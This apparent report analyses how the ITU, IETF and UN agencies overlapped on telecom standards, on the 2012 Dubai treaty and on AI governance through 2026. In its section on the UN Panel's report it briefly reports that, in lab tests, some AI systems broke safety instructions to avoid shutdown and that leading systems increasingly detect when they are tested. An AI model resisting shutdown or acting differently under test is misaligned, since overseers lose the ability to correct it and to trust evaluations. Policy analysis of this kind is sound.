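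The 2008 agreement was much more specific, because it named the body that would design the protocols. It still broke down in less than three years. The ITU publicly reaffirmed it in November 2011, according to Housley's emails, but ITU-T approved G.8113.1 a year later. Clear wording and the support of both organizations' leaders weren't enough to preserve the agreement once a large group of members wanted something it ruled out.

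The registry lasted better. Even the governments that voted for G.8113.1 in February 2011 made its approval depend on the IETF's number, and in December, when it still had no number, the study group didn't approve it. No higher body forced them to wait. A list of numbers is useful only if everybody uses the same one, and manufacturers on both sides sold equipment that relied on it. This partly supports the view that separate bodies can keep to a division of labour because they need each other's work. But that need protected only the registry, not the IETF's claim to be the only designer of MPLS protocols.

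Bodies that write tests for advanced AI don't yet depend on each other in this way. If two of them publish different tests for whether a model can help with a cyberattack, a developer can run either one without needing a number from the other. These bodies would therefore have less reason to keep an agreement about who writes which test than the ITU and the IETF have to keep theirs. Such an agreement might be stronger if one body kept something the others needed, such as a common set of incident codes or a bank of confidential test questions.

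Bryant and Morrow's practical advice is easier to follow, and it would have prevented most of the T-MPLS mistakes. They want standards bodies to start coordinating while still collecting requirements, before anyone has designed or installed anything. They also want each body to confirm, before approving a document, that the owner of every borrowed number or format has agreed to the new use.

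## What split the 2012 Dubai treaty conference?

Thirteen days after ITU-T's assembly in Dubai ended the argument over MPLS maintenance tools, the ITU's members opened a treaty conference in the same city. Governments met at the World Conference on International Telecommunications (WCIT-12) from 3 to 14 December 2012 to revise the International Telecommunication Regulations (ITRs), a treaty they had last agreed on in 1988. Of the 151 states that attended, 89 signed the new text and 55 didn't. The other seven had no right to sign.

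Some people blamed the ITU for trying to take over the Internet. Others saw a fight between governments over who should control it, or between companies over who should pay for it. Most accounts of the conference come from people who took a side. Pepper and Sharp, who wrote one of the most detailed, worked for Cisco, whose engineers had also opposed the ITU over MPLS. The civil liberties groups that followed the conference wanted to keep the ITU away from Internet policy, and the ITU published its own, much more positive account. Still, the accounts agree on most of the facts and differ mainly over which moment was decisive.

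### What the 1988 treaty was for

The International Telecommunication Regulations (ITRs) descend from nineteenth-century agreements on how to connect Europe's national telegraph systems. In 1988 governments merged the separate telegraph and telephone treaties into the ITRs. At the time, state-owned monopolies still provided most international services and carried mostly voice calls. Almost no Internet traffic crossed most countries' borders.

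Many developing countries valued the treaty for its accounting rate system. For each international call, the caller's country paid the receiving country at a rate the two had agreed on, which was often far above the real cost. People in rich countries also called poor countries more than the other way round, so the system worked as a subsidy to poor countries, paid in hard currency.

A simple example shows how much income a poor country could lose to Internet calling. Suppose callers in a rich country make 10 million minutes of calls to a poor one, callers in the poor country make 4 million minutes of calls back, and each country pays the other 50 cents for every minute its callers make. The rich country pays a net $3 million. If half of its callers' minutes move to an Internet service that pays the poor country nothing, the net payment falls to $0.5 million. The poor country loses five-sixths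 of its net income from the calls, even though people talk as much as before.

Real payments did fall. The US telecommunications regulator opted out of the system in 1997, and many other countries followed. Internet calls and companies that routed calls through the cheapest country reduced the payments further. The 1988 treaty allowed much of this, because an article on "special arrangements" let operators make deals outside the treaty's rules. The international links on which the Internet grew depended on such deals.

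By 2012, some governments wanted a new treaty because the old one dealt with an industry that no longer existed, and they thought a few general principles would be enough. Others wanted detailed rules that would cover new services, including the Internet. Several of the governments that later refused to sign had seen little need to revise the treaty.

### The quarrel of 2003 to 2005

Governments had already argued about the Internet at the World Summit on the Information Society, which the UN held in two parts, in Geneva in 2003 and Tunis in 2005. The ITU led the organising. *The World Summit on the Information Society*, published by APC, an international network of civil society groups, describes intense arguments in both parts, especially over Internet governance and how to pay for networks in poorer countries.

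The main complaint about Internet governance was that ICANN, the domain-name body, answered partly to the US government. China, Brazil, Iran and other governments wanted an intergovernmental body to take over at least some of the oversight, and the US refused.

Their compromise, the Tunis Agenda, left ICANN alone and created the Internet Governance Forum, an annual meeting at which governments, companies, engineers and campaigners discuss policy without making binding decisions. The text also offered support to both sides. Paragraph 35 reserves "Internet-related public policy issues" for governments and intergovernmental organisations, giving companies and civil society no role in them. Paragraph 55 recognises that the existing arrangements have worked effectively. Neither side had conceded the main point, and in Dubai they argued over which paragraph to cite.

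### What governments brought to Dubai

In the months before WCIT-12, Touré, the ITU's Secretary-General, insisted that the conference wouldn't be about governing the Internet. He also assured members that it would work by consensus, and on 9 December, halfway through, he tweeted that consensus was the key to its success. He couldn't guarantee either, because the conference had to consider whatever its members submitted, and a government that lost patience could ask for a vote.

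Member states submitted 1,275 proposals, according to the ITU's *Conference concludes in Dubai with 89 countries having signed the updated International Telecommunication Regulations*. Several dealt with the Internet, either explicitly or in effect. The table compares the most disputed ideas with the results, mostly as Pepper and Sharp describe them.

| Subject | What some governments wanted | What the conference adopted |
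|---|---|---|
| The Internet as a whole | A definition in the treaty, and a right for each state to regulate its "national segment" | Nothing in the treaty; a non-binding resolution |
| Names and addresses | Rules for Internet names, addresses and other identifiers, as well as telephone numbers | Rules on telephone numbers and caller identification only |
| Security | Commitments on cybersecurity and information security | An article on the "security and robustness" of networks |
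| Spam | An article on spam | An article on "unsolicited bulk electronic communications" |
| Payment for traffic | Negotiated quality of service, with charges for online services; detailed rules on commercial terms | Nothing binding; a resolution that asks an ITU-T study group to examine the subject |
| Routes | A right for states to know which routes their traffic takes | Operators choose routes by mutual agreement |
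| Access | A right for states to reach Internet websites | A right for states to use international telecommunication services, in the preamble |

Opponents of the Internet proposals therefore won most of the arguments about the treaty itself, but they still disliked several things in it. Under the security article, states should "individually and collectively endeavour" to keep networks secure and avoid technical harm. *WCIT* (2012), by EDRi, an association of European digital rights groups, reports that many people thought such vague wording would legitimise censorship and surveillance.

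Spam was even harder to settle. Under the new article, states should "take necessary measures to prevent the propagation" of unsolicited bulk messages. The US and others objected that nobody can identify spam without considering its content. To reassure them, the conference added a sentence saying that the regulations "do not address the content-related aspects of telecommunications". Pepper and Sharp point out that the two provisions are difficult to reconcile. Some African governments had a more practical concern and said spam used up a large share of their international bandwidth. Pepper and Sharp also thought that many of the delegates who supported the article didn't know about the standard technical remedies.

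Delegates also argued about whom the treaty should cover. The 1988 text applied to licensed carriers and state telephone companies, and some proposals would have extended it to a much wider range of businesses. The conference settled on a new term, "authorized operating agencies". Its supporters said it didn't widen the treaty's scope, but not everyone agreed.

### How the conference broke down

At the end of the first week, Russia, China, the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia, Algeria, Bahrain, Iraq and Sudan announced a draft that would have given governments the right to manage the Internet, including its names, numbers and addresses. The US, the UK and others kept every mention of the Internet out of the treaty. In exchange, the subject moved to a non-binding resolution proposed by Russia, which became Resolution 3.

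Resolution 3 tells the Secretary-General to continue the steps needed for the ITU to play "an active and constructive role" in developing broadband and "the multistakeholder model of the Internet". It defines that model by citing paragraph 35 of the Tunis Agenda. Several countries asked unsuccessfully for it to cite paragraph 55 as well, for balance.

The conference's chair, Mohamed Al Ghanim, who headed the UAE's telecommunications regulator, presented the resolution, the articles on security and spam, the sentence on content and a new commitment to human rights as one package. CDT, a US digital rights group, complained in *WCIT Watch Day 11* that negotiators had put the package together behind closed doors and that the final security and spam articles were never openly debated in the main sessions.

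At about 1:30 in the morning on Thursday 13 December, Al Ghanim said he wanted to take the "temperature" of the room. Delegates held up their name plates, and he declared Resolution 3 adopted by a majority. *WCIT Split After Split "Vote" On Internet Governance Resolution* (Ermert, 2012) reports that New Zealand, Sweden and Spain registered reservations. Terry Kramer, the head of the US delegation, had just told the meeting that his country hadn't come expecting to discuss the Internet.

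CDT called this process "completely illegitimate". EDRi, also a critic, adds that it later emerged that the ITU commonly tests opinion this way to help members reach consensus. In Dubai, however, the show of name plates was the decision. Working group chairs at the IETF also test opinion, by asking people to hum, but they then have to deal with the serious objections.

On Thursday evening the delegates agreed to say in the preamble that states would carry out the treaty "in a manner that respects and upholds their human rights obligations". Some governments then wanted to add that the treaty recognised "the right of access of Member States to international telecommunication services". The idea came from a proposal by Sudan and Cuba for a right to reach websites, and was aimed at US and European sanctions that restricted the two countries' access to online services. Other delegations objected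 that human rights belong to individuals, not states, and that a telecommunications conference should not create new ones.

Al Ghanim and Touré tried several times to persuade the supporters to drop the idea. After a long debate, Iran called for a vote, the only official one of the conference. The addition passed by 77 to 33, with 8 abstentions. Al Ghanim declared the treaty approved, and the US announced it wouldn't sign. Other countries followed, including the UK, whose delegation said it had come to work for revised regulations, "but not at any cost".

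### Did the ITU want a larger role?

The ITU did gain Resolution 3 in Dubai, which EDRi argues stretched the agency's mandate beyond its technical remit and into Internet policy. Touré defended the resolution in his closing remarks, saying that it would help the Internet grow and that the ITU had contributed to that growth from the beginning. The ITU could cite the resolution to justify later work, as it has done with its resolutions on AI.

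But the disputed texts came from governments. Russia proposed the resolution, the eight-country draft would have gone much further, and Sudan and Cuba started the argument about access. The chair who declared the resolution adopted was an official of one of the eight governments, not of the ITU. Touré had promised consensus and tried to prevent the dispute that ended in a vote instead.

The ITU's staff could still have given quieter encouragement that reports of public sessions wouldn't show, but the evidence that the agency caused the split is weak. Its poor reputation with one group of governments probably mattered more. EDRi describes a "climate of distrust" about the true intentions of the ITU and some of its members. Because of that distrust, even a vague sentence about security looked like the start of a takeover.

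### Control of the Internet

Conflict between governments explains much more of the split. Many of them had fought over the same question years earlier in Geneva and Tunis, under different rules. The Hindu's *89 countries sign treaty, while nearly 50 refuse* lists four objections from the states that wouldn't sign. They disliked the Internet resolution, the article on spam, and the uncertainty about which organisations the treaty would cover. They also thought an intergovernmental body should not deal with the Internet at all.

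The last of these objections is about turf, since better wording couldn't have met it. Ermert reports that for the US and its European allies, even the slightest implication for the Internet was reason enough not to sign. So governments fought the turf battle in Dubai. ICANN and the IETF had no vote, and the states that preferred them refused to sign.

It is less clear why so many countries refused a treaty that left the Internet out. CDT calls Resolution 3 the last straw for opponents. Pepper and Sharp give more weight to the vote on the preamble, which they think deterred many countries that might otherwise have signed. The vote came very late, its implications were unclear, and delegations had no time to consult their capitals.

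The numbers fit Pepper and Sharp's account fairly well. Only 33 countries voted against the addition, but 55 didn't sign the next day, so at least 22 governments that hadn't voted against it also didn't sign. The US had objected to the whole subject and would probably have refused to sign even without Thursday evening's vote, but far fewer countries might then have done the same.

The vote was also only partly about the Internet. Sudan and Cuba wanted relief from sanctions, and the ITU had a treaty open for amendment. A more popular agency with a clear mandate could have faced the same problem. A stricter rule on late amendments might have prevented it, or at least given delegations time to get instructions from their capitals.

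### Money

Companies disagreed mainly over whether online services should pay telephone operators for carrying traffic. ETNO, an association of large European telephone companies, proposed letting operators charge for better delivery of Internet traffic. Governments in countries that had lost income from international calls hoped for similar charges. Some also wanted rules on caller identification because these could help them restrict Internet calls.

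Pressure for payments was part of the reason many countries wanted a new treaty, but it didn't cause the final break. Some governments thought the payment clauses were too detailed for a treaty, and one warned that they would distort the market. On Thursday the conference agreed by consensus to replace them with a resolution. The resolution invites governments to help companies reach commercial agreements and settle disputes, and refers the rest of the problem to an ITU-T study group. EDRi lists ETNO's plan among the proposals that the conference averted. Most European governments still refused to sign, even though European companies had wanted a treaty that would help them charge more.

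Money probably explains why so many countries signed better than it explains why others refused. A government that had lost millions in call payments, or that paid for bandwidth full of spam, had reasons to support a stronger treaty even if it had no interest in censorship. Touré had these countries in mind when he said that the signatories were home to the great majority of the world's unconnected people. Russia and China might have found far fewer allies if the existing system had worked better for poorer countries.

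### Countries that crossed the lines

Both sides included democracies and developing countries, so the split was not simply about political system or wealth. Brazil signed, and Pepper and Sharp name it among the leaders of the signatories. Kenya, Costa Rica, Colombia and the Philippines didn't sign in Dubai. Before the signing, CDT had listed all but Colombia among the countries that wanted to consult at home first.

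India hesitated in public. The Hindu reports that the Indian delegation initially backed the treaty and the resolution. In its statement, India supported the new regulations, four of the five resolutions and the "broad thrust" of the fifth, Resolution 3. It then asked for time to consider the wider effects, on instructions from the telecommunications minister, Kapil Sibal. Sibal preferred multistakeholder decisions about the Internet and wanted the whole cabinet to decide.

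India's case complicates the view that states cause the splits. Telecommunications officials in a delegation and ministers at home can want different things, or at least notice different risks, and the national position depends on who gets the final say. The case also shows that the number of signatures that Friday was only a rough guide to what governments wanted, since some of the 55 countries that didn't sign firmly opposed the treaty and others hadn't decided.

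### Two versions of one treaty

The new text took effect on 1 January 2015 for the countries that had accepted it, while the others kept the 1988 version. Digital Watch's *World Conference on International Telecommunications (WCIT-12)* calls the outcome a stalemate, with states bound by two sets of regulations. Under international treaty law, which text applies between two countries generally depends on what each has accepted. If both have accepted the 2012 text, they use it. If only one has, they use the 1988 text that they share.

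This has caused little practical trouble because most operators deal with each other through commercial contracts, which both versions of the treaty allow. EDRi had expected the new text to make little difference to the Internet, at least at first. It was more worried that governments would use the articles on security and spam to justify restrictions on speech. That harm is difficult to measure, because a government that wants to filter the Internet can do it under national law without mentioning the ITRs.

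Both sides later surveyed operators, and the ITU's *Final Report of the Expert Group on ITRs* (2026) describes the results. European governments found no operators in their region that used the ITRs and no problems from having two versions. The RCC, the post-Soviet grouping, found that operators in its region did apply the regulations, sometimes by naming them in contracts. Both surveys may be accurate, since the industry works differently in the two regions. But each came from governments that already had a firm position, and the RCC's evidence that operators use the treaty doesn't show that having two versions hurts them. On that point, the report records only a general complaint that having two versions makes the regulations work less well and harms the ITU's image.

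Governments that rejected the 2012 text also rejected its much less contentious commitments on clearer roaming prices, access for people with disabilities, electronic waste and the misuse of telephone numbers. The loss was probably small, because they could still act on these subjects at home. It happened because the same document combined ordinary improvements with a dispute about who should run the Internet.

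### Three reviews and no agreement

A resolution adopted in Dubai asked the ITU's next Plenipotentiary Conference to consider reviewing the treaty every eight years. Pepper and Sharp thought this could lead to another WCIT in 2020, but the ITU instead set up three successive expert groups, all open to every member state. The first met four times in 2017 and 2018, the second six times between 2019 and 2022, and the third six times between October 2023 and January 2026. After these 16 meetings, the members still disagreed about what to do with the treaty.

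The third group couldn't even agree on whether to go through the treaty clause by clause. Some members thought this was the obvious way to review it, while others said it was outside the group's instructions. The group took until its second meeting to approve a work plan, and did so only on the understanding that the plan wouldn't limit what members could submit. Its final report lists four possible ways forward:

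- stop discussing the ITRs, since there is no consensus
- stop until there is a consensus
- set up yet another expert group
- hold a new WCIT to revise, shorten or abolish the treaty

Members didn't agree on any of them. Some thought a treaty was too inflexible for a fast-changing market. Others wanted it to cover many new subjects, from satellite constellations and spam to taxation and AI.

One contributor, listed as Hill, drafted clauses under which governments would try to make AI systems used in the international telecommunications network transparent, including by disclosing their training data. Governments would also make the builders of these systems accountable for what the systems produce, and keep AI from having full autonomous control of critical network infrastructure. In January 2026 Hill also sent the group a paper, "Call for AI Red Lines". The drafted clauses appear only in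 an annex of individual statements, so they are far from being ITU policy. But they show how AI could enter a treaty about telephone traffic without any decision to start AI talks.

The RCC made the fullest case for a new conference. In a statement attached to the report, it argued that some countries write technology treaties within their own regional organisations, which are closed to outsiders, and then block similar work at the ITU. It said this leaves developing countries without such organisations with nothing. It proposed that interested countries revise the ITRs and let everyone else keep the 1988 text.

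The complaint about closed clubs is reasonable, and post-Soviet states weren't the only ones that wanted a revision. Ghana had sent the expert group a paper supporting one. But the RCC's plan would permanently leave the ITU with two treaties, and possibly a third, which is the problem other members complain about. It also assumes that the countries left outside wouldn't object, which is hard to believe after 2012.

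### The argument at PP-26

The dispute went to the Plenipotentiary Conference in Doha in November 2026 (PP-26) through Resolution 146, which governs reviews of the treaty. The resolution's title had already narrowed from "periodic review and revision" in the ITU's *Resolution 146 (Rev. Dubai, 2018)* (2018) to "periodic review" in the ITU's *Resolution 146 (Rev. Bucharest, 2022)* (2022).

Supporters of reopening the treaty kept pressing for it. At the expert group's last meeting, Belarus, Tajikistan, the RCC and Russian organisations including the operators MegaFon and Rostelecom set out steps towards a revision and a new WCIT, as the RCC (2026) reported. In a presentation, the RCC (2026) listed the ITRs and a WCIT among its priorities for Doha. On 7 November, two days before the Doha conference opened, a group of African countries proposed changes to Resolution 146, according to CircleID's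 *ITU Meeting in Doha to Consider Proposals Affecting Global Internet Governance*.

On the other side, the Council of the European Union opposed both a new WCIT and any substantive revision. The Internet Society also opposed new negotiations because of what had happened in 2012. Some proposals would have ended the reviews.

The outcome isn't yet public. CircleID reported on 28 November that the ITU's closing announcement didn't explain how governments had resolved these proposals, and that only authorised ITU users could open the provisional Final Acts, the official record of what the conference adopted. The 158 signatures on those acts reveal little about the ITRs, because the acts cover everything the conference did.

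### Where the comparison with AI fails

The Dubai conference is a limited guide to what would happen if governments tried to write a treaty on advanced AI, mainly because the Internet already had working institutions in 2012. A government that refused to sign still had ICANN, the IETF and the commercial contracts between operators, so it lost little by refusing.

In terms of the game of two standards, the refusers had an excellent outside option. The majority could outvote them but couldn't make them sign, and it had little to offer that they didn't already have. Governments have no comparable system of limits on AI to fall back on, so if talks about limits failed, companies would carry on without any.

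Delegates in Dubai also had a treaty text to argue over and a deadline at the end of the second week. No draft treaty on limits for advanced AI has reached that stage, so rivalry between bodies is unlikely to cause a public walkout any time soon. If it does damage, it is more likely to do so by keeping negotiations from starting, which is much harder to detect or blame on anyone.

Governments may also divide differently over AI. In Dubai, most European states opposed a larger intergovernmental role because they were content with the bodies that ran the Internet. Yet Finland and Norway led the September 2026 declaration on human control of AI. A government can oppose ITU involvement in domain names and still want governments to set rules for AI, though perhaps not at the ITU.

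Two versions of an AI treaty could also be much more dangerous than two versions of the ITRs. Two countries connecting a phone call can use whichever text they have both accepted. But a limit on training dangerous models doesn't work if only two countries agree to it, because a dangerous system built in any country can do harm in all the others.

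## Has overlap among UN bodies held back work on AI risks?

By 2025, the ITU, UNESCO and ODET (the technology office in the UN Secretariat) all had a claim to AI. The General Assembly created two new bodies, the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue, instead of choosing among the three, which now jointly support both new bodies. An arrangement like this could settle a turf battle, or it could move the battle into meetings that outsiders don't see.

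### Three claims to one subject

The ITU has run AI for Good, a programme of summits, competitions and training, since 2017. The agency's highest body, the Plenipotentiary Conference, didn't adopt a resolution on AI until 2022. Staff therefore worked on AI for five years before the conference gave them specific instructions, which fits the idea that officials look for new subjects themselves.

Governments then backed them, including some that agree on little else. Resolution 214 of 2022 combined European proposals with a draft from Canada and the United States, *Artificial intelligence technologies and telecommunications/ICTs* (2022). Two years later, Australia, Canada and the United States (2024) proposed another resolution for the ITU's standards sector, with wording that kept the work "within the mandate of the Union". An Asia-Pacific proposal, APT's *New Res (AI)*, called for standards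 work on the safety of AI in telecommunications. A Chinese delegate led it, with help from India, Malaysia and Iran. Egypt sponsored a resolution on technical help for developing countries and had to address concerns from regional groups and individual countries before it was adopted, according to MEA Tech Watch's *Egypt Leads Adoption of UN Resolution on AI in Telecom Development*.

UNESCO came to AI through ethics, which it had already worked on in medicine and biology. Its members adopted a recommendation on the ethics of AI in 2021. When the Global Dialogue opened, UNESCO's Director-General, Khaled El-Enany, talked mainly about protecting cultures and languages.

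ODET's claim comes from the Secretary-General's side of the UN. In 2024 an advisory board set up by António Guterres proposed a "small, agile" AI office within the Secretariat and a global AI fund starting with $10 billion. The title of Devex's *Biden administration douses U.N.'s AI governance aspirations* suggests that the US government was already resisting such plans. ODET took over from the technology envoy's office in 2025 and now describes itself as the focal point for digital cooperation across the UN.

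Resolution 79/325, which the Assembly adopted in August 2025, asked the Secretary-General to draw on expertise from across the UN system for the Panel and the Dialogue. The ITU, UNESCO and ODET became the joint secretariat for both, with support from the Secretary-General's executive office. The ITU and UNESCO coordinated the first Dialogue, and all three helped select the Panel's members. This looks like a compromise between agencies that each wanted the work, though it may simply have been the cheapest way to staff two new bodies.

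### The working group and its list of projects

The ITU and UNESCO also lead the Inter-Agency Working Group on AI, which brings together more than 60 UN entities. The group has written common ethical principles and a white paper on AI governance. In December 2025 the General Assembly asked it to map the UN's training programmes on AI.

The UN has two coordinators for AI, the working group and ODET. Their jobs differ a little, since the working group mostly pools information from the agencies while ODET advises the UN's leadership. But an official who wants to know what the UN is doing about AI could reasonably ask either.

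Each year the ITU compiles a list of the UN's AI projects. The list had 406 entries in 2024 and 729 in 2025, an increase of 80%, and an online version now has more than 800. Some of the increase may come from better reporting, since the ITU told its Council that an internal review of its own AI work had improved the list. Agencies also have a reason to list as many projects as they can, because a long list supports requests for funding.

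The totals don't show how many projects concern advanced AI risks. The ITU's programme suggests the share is small. It includes robotics clubs for schoolchildren in five African countries, an advice service for farmers in Lesotho, and a map of places where people can't receive emergency alerts on their phones. The items closest to advanced AI risks are new standards on security threats from AI agents and a report that an academic advisory group is writing on subjects including artificial general intelligence.

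Most of these projects probably don't hold back safety work directly, because the people who build a farming chatbot usually couldn't test a frontier model for dangerous abilities. The indirect effect may be larger, because a government can point to 800 UN projects as proof that the world is dealing with AI, even if very few of them concern the most serious risks.

Severe AI risks can also involve agencies that never sought to work on them. Arete News' *ITU expands global digital agenda from AI to lunar communications* (2026) links to its report on a "rogue AI" incident at OpenAI, after which the company notified UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development agency, of more than 16,000 attempts to target its system. UNCTAD responded by calling for mandatory incident reporting. This means another UN body is taking positions on a subject the OECD already works on, but it would be odd to call that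 empire-building.

### The July 2026 Dialogue

The Global Dialogue met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* reports that more than 3,000 people took part, including over 60 ministers and delegations from 163 countries. Just after the meeting, the co-chairs had given lower figures of 2,200 participants from over 100 countries, according to the Global Network Initiative's *Reflections on the Inaugural UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026). Even by the higher count, roughly 30 of the UN's 193 members sent no delegation.

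Governments had made their priorities fairly clear in advance. *Multilateral AI Diplomacy* (2026), the United Nations Foundation's summary of a meeting of ambassadors and experts that February, reports that governments wanted the Dialogue to focus strongly on development and didn't want to choose between innovation and safety. It also includes "strong cautions" against duplicating other forums and letting mandates drift. In the written consultation that followed, governments put capacity-building ahead of safety, unlike most other groups.

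This ranking doesn't mean governments oppose safety work. A country with nobody able to evaluate a model can't contribute much to a discussion of how to test one, so some training has to come first. But this training is specialised, and a general course on using AI wouldn't provide it.

The United States sent only working-level officials. Katie Strickland, a senior adviser in the White House science office, spoke about adopting AI, economic growth and protecting liberty. The low rank was consistent with the US's earlier decision to call for a recorded vote on the Panel's members and vote against them. Common Dreams reported that Michael Kratsios, a White House adviser, told the February summit in New Delhi that the US totally rejected global governance of AI.

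The co-chairs' summary covers the gap between countries that have AI and those that don't, investment in computing power and skills, human rights, the protection of children, and international cooperation. CADE's list of recurring themes doesn't include severe risks, although one of the Dialogue's four main sessions covered safe, secure and trustworthy AI. Participants in the closed discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarise were fairly positive about the meeting. Several saw it as the first real chance for developing countries to shape the rules, but others found it abstract.

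More than 500 of the written submissions included a request to continue the process after July. The Assembly has so far mandated only one more session, while the Panel has a three-year term. Unless governments renew the Dialogue, it will end while the Panel is still writing reports meant to inform it.

### The Panel's first report

The Panel first met on 3 March 2026 and published its preliminary report less than four months later, on 1 July. By comparison, the UN's climate panel takes six to seven years over each assessment and its biodiversity counterpart takes three, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. The longer cycles give outside scientists more time to check drafts.

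The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) gives severe risks a prominent place. The Panel warns that the gap between fast-improving AI and the methods for managing its risks "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". It finds no reliable way to keep control of highly autonomous systems. In laboratory tests, some systems have broken their safety instructions to avoid being shut down. Leading systems are also getting better at recognising when they are being tested, which could make test results misleading.

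The Panel also says that countries use dozens of separate instruments meant to build ethics and human rights into AI, but that few include a way to measure whether they work in practice. It describes the institutions that could assess models independently as still "embryonic", and says that most countries, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to assess frontier models at all.

The UN's strongest warning about advanced AI came from a body supported by three agencies with overlapping roles. Tanner and colleagues report that some participants thought it had moved the UN's account of AI beyond capacity-building into safety and security. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that overlap keeps severe risks off the UN's agenda.

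However, the Panel made no policy recommendations. Its co-chairs, the Canadian AI scientist Yoshua Bengio and the Philippine journalist Maria Ressa, defended this choice, but they had little alternative. UNRIC's *UN AI panel begins work on global impact study* explains that the Panel's role excludes setting rules, enforcing standards and prescribing policy. The Panel could still compare options without picking one, as the climate panel does when it estimates what different measures would achieve. A planned short report on how well governance instruments work might include some comparisons of this kind.

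The Panel can warn governments that nobody knows how to control a certain kind of system, and the Dialogue can discuss the warning, but neither has the job of drafting a response. The General Assembly designed them this way, so better cooperation between the agencies wouldn't change that.

### How independent is the Panel?

Governments argued over the Panel's independence before it existed. Developing countries, negotiating as a bloc, wanted a loose link through which governments could give the Panel guidance, and a bigger role in nominating experts. Rich countries strongly opposed any channel for government influence. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, there was much wider agreement that the Panel should be independent of big technology companies.

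The argument resumed within a week of publication, when Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) complained in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* that the Panel names its donors (Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund) but doesn't say how much each gave or on what conditions. The Panel also published no declarations of its members' interests, which are standard in comparable bodies. The European Medicines Agency, for example, publishes its experts' declarations in a searchable database. Tucker and colleagues say that none of this is evidence that anyone has captured the Panel. Dignum sat on the advisory board that recommended creating it.

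Tucker and colleagues also object to how the Panel presents its evidence. Its mandate is to record disagreements among scientists as well as consensus, but it mostly describes a "broad consensus" and adds that no member has to endorse every point. It warns against relying on AI developers to assess their own systems, but relies heavily on evidence from developers. They also see no reason for frontier AI and catastrophic risk to get so much more space than the harms of existing systems, and note that this emphasis matches the research interests of some of the Panel's best-known members.

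The first two complaints are strong. The third is weaker, because a panel asked to assess risks has good reason to give more space to those that could be irreversible. But the Panel could easily have explained how it chose its priorities, and a government that dislikes the warnings can now blame them on who took part.

Tucker and colleagues say the Panel's secretariat sits within ODET, which has its own policy mandate, and they want a firewall between the two. Putting all the UN's AI work under one lead office to reduce overlap would make that separation harder, since the scientists would depend on officials whose policies they might need to criticise.

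### A second report on the same risks

The International AI Safety Report, which Bengio also chairs, covers much of the same material as the Panel. The British government commissioned it after the first AI summit in 2023, and about 30 governments have named experts to advise on it. It focuses on the capabilities and risks of general-purpose AI. The Panel has a broader subject that includes farming, jobs, culture and the environment.

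The two mostly duplicate each other on advanced AI risks. Both cover biological threats and cyberattacks, and both find gaps in how developers measure and reduce risks before releasing a system.

The main argument for having both the UN panel and the Safety Report is that they reach different audiences. A government that took no part in the summits may pay more attention to a panel appointed by the General Assembly that includes scientists from China, Russia, Iran and the United States. But the Safety Report's audience is wider than its origins suggest. Participants in the discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarise said its risk categories (misuse, malfunction and systemic risk) now appear in Chinese AI law.

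The two reports are a weaker check on each other than they would be if different people led them. If Bengio's judgement about a risk is wrong, or the published research that both groups draw on is wrong, both reports could repeat the mistake. But a shared chair makes it easier to avoid needless contradictions and to plan who covers what.

The overlap doesn't seem to have delayed either report, so its main drawback is the time it takes from scientists. Dividing the subject could save some of that time. The Safety Report might follow the technical evidence on frontier models, while the Panel studies how AI affects countries that don't build them. The Panel already seems to be moving this way. Besides the brief on governance instruments, it plans short reports on the environment and on child safety, neither of which is central to the Safety Report. It would be a loss, though, if the Panel dropped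 severe risks altogether, because it is the only scientific body on AI that answers to every government.

### The ITU's own summit and commission

The ITU had its own events to promote while it was helping to run the Dialogue. It had held an annual AI Governance Dialogue before the UN created one with almost the same name. In ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), Secretary-General Doreen Bogdan-Martin presented the agency as a neutral global platform where everyone has a seat at the table. The UN now describes the Global Dialogue in much the same way.

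The 2026 AI for Good summit opened on the Dialogue's second day. The summit and a UN forum on the information society together attracted over 12,000 participants from 177 countries, according to eTrade for all's *Geneva Digital Week unites the world to harness AI for humanity* (2026). The schedule saved small delegations a second trip to Geneva and may have brought more ministers to the Dialogue, but it also put a two-day meeting about rules next to a much larger one about applications. Giulio Coppi of the digital rights group Access Now complained that the Dialogue had warned about AI's risks while the summit spent the week listening to what industry means by "good".

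Five days before the summit, the ITU launched the AI for Good Global Commission. Its roughly 44 members include the heads of state or government of Rwanda, Estonia and Singapore, executives from Nvidia, Amazon and Anthropic, and the heads of UN agencies. In *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?*, Stokel-Walker (2026) reports that the US and Chinese governments are absent, and that an open letter criticised the lack of civil society and academic members. The commission is modelled on one for broadband that the ITU and UNESCO set up in 2010.

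The commission is the clearest case of a UN agency adding a forum just as the Assembly's own was starting. It competes with the Dialogue for leaders' attention, but not over safety rules, because it can't make any and its stated priority is the 2.2 billion people who are still offline. A president or chief executive who gives the UN one day a year for AI might now spend it on Internet access. No one knows whether they would otherwise have spent that day on advanced AI risks.

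### What the Doha conference decided about AI

Governments reviewed the ITU's role in AI at the Plenipotentiary Conference in Doha in November 2026, where they had six proposals to change Resolution 214. The African, Arab and European regional groups and Australia submitted modest ones, and China, India and Vietnam jointly submitted another.

The sixth came from the United States, which had helped write the original. In CircleID's *Maintaining the ITU “Artificial Intelligence” Resolution*, the consultant Anthony Rutkowski describes a plan to replace the words "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", remove references to shared concerns, and prohibit the ITU from work that supports AI governance, regulation or ethics. The ITU's list of the United States' *Proposals for the work of the Conference* (2026) shows that the text arrived on 25 October, about two weeks before the conference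 opened. If governments had adopted it, the ITU might have had to leave the joint secretariat, because helping to run a dialogue on AI governance is work that supports AI governance.

The EU's request that the ITU keep to its mandate was much milder. The Council of the European Union cited the AI for Good summits as an example of work it supported.

Gibson lists the agreed priorities as the secure and interoperable use of AI, international standards and best practices, and training for developing countries. Arete News calls this an expansion of the ITU's AI work. The list doesn't include governance, regulation or ethics, perhaps because the US got part of what it wanted, or perhaps only because the announcement was brief. The provisional Final Acts would probably show which explanation is right, but they remain closed to the public.

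The conference didn't give the ITU a leading role on advanced AI risks. Security and testing are relevant to those risks, and so is training if it produces people who can evaluate models. But none of the published priorities concerns loss of control or limits on dangerous systems.

### Rivalry between agencies, or governments' priorities?

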